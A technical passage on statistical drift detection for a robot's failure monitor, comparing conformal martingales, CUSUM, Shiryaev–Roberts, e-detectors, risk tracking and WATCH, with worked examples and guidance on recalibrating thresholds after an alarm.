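The drift monitor can use a conformal test martingale, whose capital grows when new numbers are unusually high. The worked examples below use a simple bet from *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017). This bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 if the p-value is below 0.5, and by 0.5 otherwise.

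In normal operation, about half the bets win. A win and a loss together multiply the capital by 0.75, so after 100 normal successes it has fallen from 1 to about 0.0000006. If the camera then slips and every later success has a higher maximum than all of the first 100, the p-values stay below 0.5 for the next 100 successes, and every bet wins. A new martingale would pass the limit of 20 after eight wins, but this one needs 43. After 1,000 normal successes, it would need 363 wins.

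Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to the length of the normal period before it. A gentler bet loses capital more slowly but has the same problem. In simulations for *Retrain or not retrain*, the median capital after a million normal observations was 10^(−1720).

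The CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures solve this by restarting the bets. If f(p_n) is the factor from the latest bet, their values are

CUSUM: C_n = f(p_n) × max(C_{n−1}, 1)

Shiryaev–Roberts: V_n = f(p_n) × (V_{n−1} + 1),

and both start at 0. C_n is the capital of a bettor who started with 1 at the best possible moment in hindsight. V_n is the combined capital of many bettors, one of whom starts with 1 at each success.

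In the table, wins and losses alternate for 100 normal successes before the camera slips. The limit is 20 for the single martingale and 1,000 for the other two procedures.

| Successes since the slip | Single martingale | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000006 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.0000008 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 7.6 | 58 |
| 12 | 0.00007 | 130 | 1,035 (alarm) |
| 18 | 0.0008 | 1,478 (alarm) | – |
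| 43 | 21 (alarm) | – | – |

The first 100 successes barely affect CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, which would take just as long to detect a change after 1,000. Test-time contamination still affects all three procedures. With only ten normal successes in the reference pool, the p-values can rise above 0.5 again starting with the eleventh new one. In one run on wine data in *Retrain or not retrain*, the evidence stopped growing for this reason.

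### What a run length of 1,000 allows

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts are faster than the single martingale but give a weaker guarantee. The single martingale with a limit of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false drift alarm. With a limit of 1,000, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts guarantee that, if nothing ever changes, the expected number of successes before a false drift alarm (the average run length) is at least 1,000. The detection delay is the number of successes between a real change and the alarm, provided no alarm came before the change.

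Suppose false drift alarms arrive at a steady rate of one per 1,000 successes. The chance of at least one is then about 5% within the first 51 successes, 63% within 1,000 and 95% within 3,000. A monitor with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm has an infinite average run length, because in 95% of cases it never raises one.

The run length also varies widely around its average. *Retrain or not retrain* simulated the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with a target of one million observations. The mean was 1.125 million, but the median was 0.78 million, and a quarter of the runs ended before 0.32 million. A steady alarm rate would give almost the same ratio of median to mean.

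A monitor that raises a false alarm at the first success half the time and at the 2,000th otherwise has an average run length of just over 1,000, so a guarantee on the average alone does not exclude it. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas rule this out for their procedures by also proving that the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m divided by the target run length. With a target of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 50 successes is at most 5%.

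The right run length depends on how often the robot works. For a warehouse fleet that completes 1,000 picks a day, an average run length of 1,000 could mean about one false drift alarm a day. A surgical robot might take years to complete 1,000 procedures.

### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a general proof of the run-length guarantee. An e-detector is a non-negative process M whose average value, at any stopping time τ, is at most the average of τ when nothing has changed:

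E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ].

The Shiryaev–Roberts value satisfies this because one new unit of capital enters at each success and fair bets don't increase the total on average. If N is the time when M first reaches 1,000, then E[N] ≥ E[M_N] ≥ 1,000, which is the guarantee. CUSUM is never larger than Shiryaev–Roberts, so it has the same guarantee but can't raise an alarm sooner at the same limit. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend Shiryaev–Roberts unless the user can compute a lower valid limit for CUSUM.

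The guarantee doesn't make the alarms informative. If every factor is 1, meaning no bet is ever placed, the Shiryaev–Roberts value equals the number of successes so far, and the alarm goes off at the 1,000th.

The same restarts can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues note that this works if the bettors' starting capitals add up to at most 1 instead of being 1 each. For example, the bettor who starts at success k could receive 1/(k(k+1)), and the monitor could raise an alarm when any bettor reaches 20. The drawback is a detection delay that typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

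| Procedure | Limit | Guarantee | Delay after 100 normal successes | Delay after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single martingale | 20 | 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm | 43 | 363 |
| Weighted restarts | 20 | 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm | 31 | 42 |
| CUSUM | 1,000 | run length of at least 1,000 | 18 | 18 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | 1,000 | run length of at least 1,000 | 12 | 12 |

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also use weighted restarts. In their simulation, normally distributed observations shifted by 1.2 standard deviations. Their procedure detected the latest changes about 350 times faster than a single martingale, with both limited to a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm.

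They also found a weakness in CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts when the user spreads the capital over several kinds of bet. The usual formulas divide the current capital by the capital at an earlier time. This completely removes the effect of the normal period if there is one fixed bet, but with several bets, the normal period has already shifted most of the capital to whichever bet lost least, which may be the wrong one after the change. The detection delay can then grow with the square root of the target run length. Starting a fresh mixture of bets at each success avoids this, and with scores learned from the data, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the target run length. These results assume independent observations and one abrupt change, which fits a slipped camera better than a gradually wearing gripper.

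### Two earlier procedures

Volkhonskiy and colleagues dealt with lost capital by resetting the capital to 1 whenever it fell below 1. Their conformal martingale is "inductive" because it compares every observation with a fixed training set, which saves computation. They acknowledge that resetting removes the martingale's theoretical guarantee, so they checked false alarms by simulation. But the reset capital equals the CUSUM value whenever either is above 1, so the later e-detector proof gives their procedure a run-length guarantee.

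In their main tests, the mean of a normal distribution shifted after about 100 observations, and they set the limits so that 5% of runs had a false alarm before the shift. For a shift of one standard deviation, the average delay was 14 observations with the bet used above and 133 with one that averaged over many power bets. Both used a score that assumed normally distributed data. With a score based on distances to the nearest training points, which doesn't assume this, the average delay for the bet used above was 34 observations. It was six for a CUSUM procedure that was given both exact distributions.

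*Retrain or not retrain* turns these procedures into a rule for when to retrain a prediction model. The user splits the training data into three parts, trains a model on each pair of parts, and starts a martingale on the part left out. All three martingales then continue on new observations. The user retrains when two of the three capitals reach 100, or when two of the three Shiryaev–Roberts values reach the model's target lifespan. The first condition detects changes that happen early, before the martingales have lost much capital, and the second detects later ones.

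If retraining needs planning, the user can instead set its date in advance and move it earlier only on strong evidence. For this, the paper replaces Shiryaev–Roberts with CUSUM and finds the limit by simulation. For a lifespan of one million observations, a limit of 400,000 gives at most a 3% chance of an early false alarm from either condition over the whole lifespan. This limit applies only to the bet used in the simulation.

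The paper tested the procedures on a change from white to red wines, with a model that predicted their quality. When the change came after 1,000 white wines and the score was based on a neural network's errors, the median delay was 55 red wines for the single martingale, 55 for CUSUM and 51 for Shiryaev–Roberts. The delay depended more on the score than on the procedure. A score that measured only how unfamiliar a wine's properties were gave delays of 27 to 29, while the absolute errors of one of the other models gave delays of over 500.

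### Tracking the false-alarm rate itself

A drift alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the threshold has become worse. If the highest scores in successful episodes rise from about 3 to about 4 and the threshold is 4.6, the new scores are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, but false alarms may still be rare.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore tests for an increase in harm, measured as risk. The user chooses a loss between fixed limits, and the risk is its average. For a failure monitor, the loss could be 1 if a successful episode crosses the threshold and 0 otherwise, making the risk the episode-level false-alarm rate.

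The method computes an upper confidence bound on the original risk from held-out data. As new labelled results arrive, it updates a lower confidence bound on the current risk that holds at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a user-chosen tolerance. If the risk has not increased by more than that tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, even if the data drift in harmless ways.

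The user can also set an absolute limit, such as a false-alarm rate of 10%. A simple betting version triples the capital after each success with a false alarm and multiplies it by 7/9 after each success without one. As long as the false-alarm rate is at most 10%, the average factor is at most 1. If the rate rises to 30%, a typical run of 20 successes has six false alarms, and the capital reaches about 22, just above the limit of 20.

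Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on image classifiers. Of the several kinds of distortion they applied to handwritten digits, only shifting the digits consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points. People would probably consider that the mildest distortion. When they added fog to photographs, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

If the risk can vary over time, the method tests its average since deployment, which can hide a late change. Suppose 1,000 successes had a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the rate then rises to 30%. The average stays below 10% for another 250 successes, so an alarm from the test during that time would count as false. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the same kind of average. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that starts a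 new test at every observation. This reduces the influence of older observations, but it no longer limits the probability of ever giving a false alarm. It guarantees only that the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least 1/δ.

Risk tracking also does not detect a change that lowers all the scores. False alarms become rarer, but the scores of failed episodes may now stay below the threshold too. An exchangeability test that bets on both high and low scores can detect such a change.

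### WATCH and benign changes

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts to some changes and raises an alarm for others. It distinguishes covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes, from concept shift, where the same input leads to different results. For the Square task, the input could be the nut's starting position and the result the episode's highest score. Covariate shift would then mean the nut starts far from the peg more often, while concept shift would mean scores rise at the same starting positions, perhaps because the gripper is worn.

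WATCH handles covariate shift by weighting the calibration data. Suppose 20% of calibration episodes started far from the peg, but 50% of new episodes do. Each far calibration episode gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each near one gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The p-value becomes the weighted share of scores at least as high as the new one. If the weights are correct, the weighted p-values are uniform again, and the probability of ever giving a false alarm is at most 1/c, as usual. A network estimates the weights from the inputs as they arrive.

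A second martingale monitors only the inputs. When it crosses its limit, WATCH starts adjusting the weights. If the main martingale still raises an alarm, the covariate shift is probably too large to correct. If the main martingale raises an alarm while the second stays low, the cause is probably concept shift.

The failure threshold has to use the same weights as the drift monitor. Suppose 20% of successful episodes start far away, all false alarms come from these episodes, and the overall false alarm rate is 5%. Then 25% of the far successes cause a false alarm. If half of the successes start far away, the overall rate rises to 12.5%. A weighted drift monitor would treat this change as benign and raise no alarm, but an unweighted failure threshold would now interrupt more than twice as many successes.

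Earlier versions of *WATCH* omitted an assumption from the main theorem, and the current version includes a counterexample with three observations. The theorem now requires that each observation depend on the values of the earlier ones but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues report that the correction doesn't affect the covariate-shift method or their experiments.

In one experiment, the mix of people in a medical spending survey changed after 500 of 3,000 test points. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though the unweighted prediction intervals contained the true value more often than the 90% target. The weighted method adapted to the change, narrowed its intervals and raised no alarm. In another test, on brightened photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes, but it did when 70% of the photographs had the strongest brightening.

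They also measured how quickly the methods detected concept shift. The table gives the average delay over 200 runs, in data points. In the first two columns, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 1%. In the last two, the target run length is 20,000.

| Data | WATCH | Risk tracking | WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts | Risk tracking with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
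| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected the change more than three times as fast under the stricter guarantee. Under the run-length guarantee, the difference was much smaller and disappeared for bike rentals, although Prinster and colleagues describe WATCH as significantly faster. Ordinary conformal martingales were about as fast as the weighted ones throughout, so the advantage of weighting is that it avoids unnecessary alarms.

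These experiments used tables and photographs, and the results may not carry over to robots. A delay of 116 data points would mean 116 successful episodes if each supplies one number. Estimating the weights from a few dozen episodes would also be hard, especially if the inputs are camera images.

### Recalibrating after a drift alarm

The safest response is to fix the cause if possible, then record new successful episodes and calibrate a new threshold. At α = 0.05, this takes at least 19 successes. If the user chooses the number of successes in advance and starts recording only after the drift alarm, the new episodes are independent of the data that triggered it. The usual guarantee then applies, provided nothing else changes. A person may need to supervise the robot until the new threshold is ready.

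Reusing episodes from before the alarm can bias the threshold in either direction. In the earlier example, Shiryaev–Roberts raised the alarm 12 successes after the camera slipped, so the latest 19 successes include seven from before the slip, all with lower maxima. The threshold would then be the highest of only the 12 maxima from after the slip, and the false-alarm rate would average 1/13, or 7.7%, instead of 5%.

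If the alarm was false, the latest episodes are unrepresentative in the opposite way, because unusually high scores triggered the alarm. Suppose the last 12 maxima all came from the upper half of the normal distribution. A threshold at the highest of them would give an average false-alarm rate of about 3.8%, half the rate for 12 ordinary maxima, so the monitor would miss more failures.

*Retrain or not retrain* leaves open which data to use for retraining, but suggests running a martingale backwards from the most recent observation and stopping where it detects a change. This may find a good training set, but it would choose calibration episodes by looking at their scores, which the rank argument does not allow.

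Stopping the robot at every alarm also biases the data, as it does with adaptive conformal inference. Suppose nothing has changed, and 5% of the episodes that would have succeeded exceed the old threshold and never finish. If the user calibrates a new threshold on the 95% that finished, 5% of similar episodes would exceed it too, so the average false-alarm rate would rise to 9.75%. After ten recalibrations, it would be 43%. The automatic stop should therefore be off while the user records new calibration episodes.

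An engineer may want to keep the old threshold if the new successes show no problem with it. One safe rule is to record 19 new successful episodes and use either the old threshold or the highest score in those episodes, whichever is higher. The result is at least as high as the threshold from the 19 episodes alone, so the average false-alarm rate is still at most 5%. But the rule never lowers the threshold, so it is a poor choice after a change that made the scores fall.
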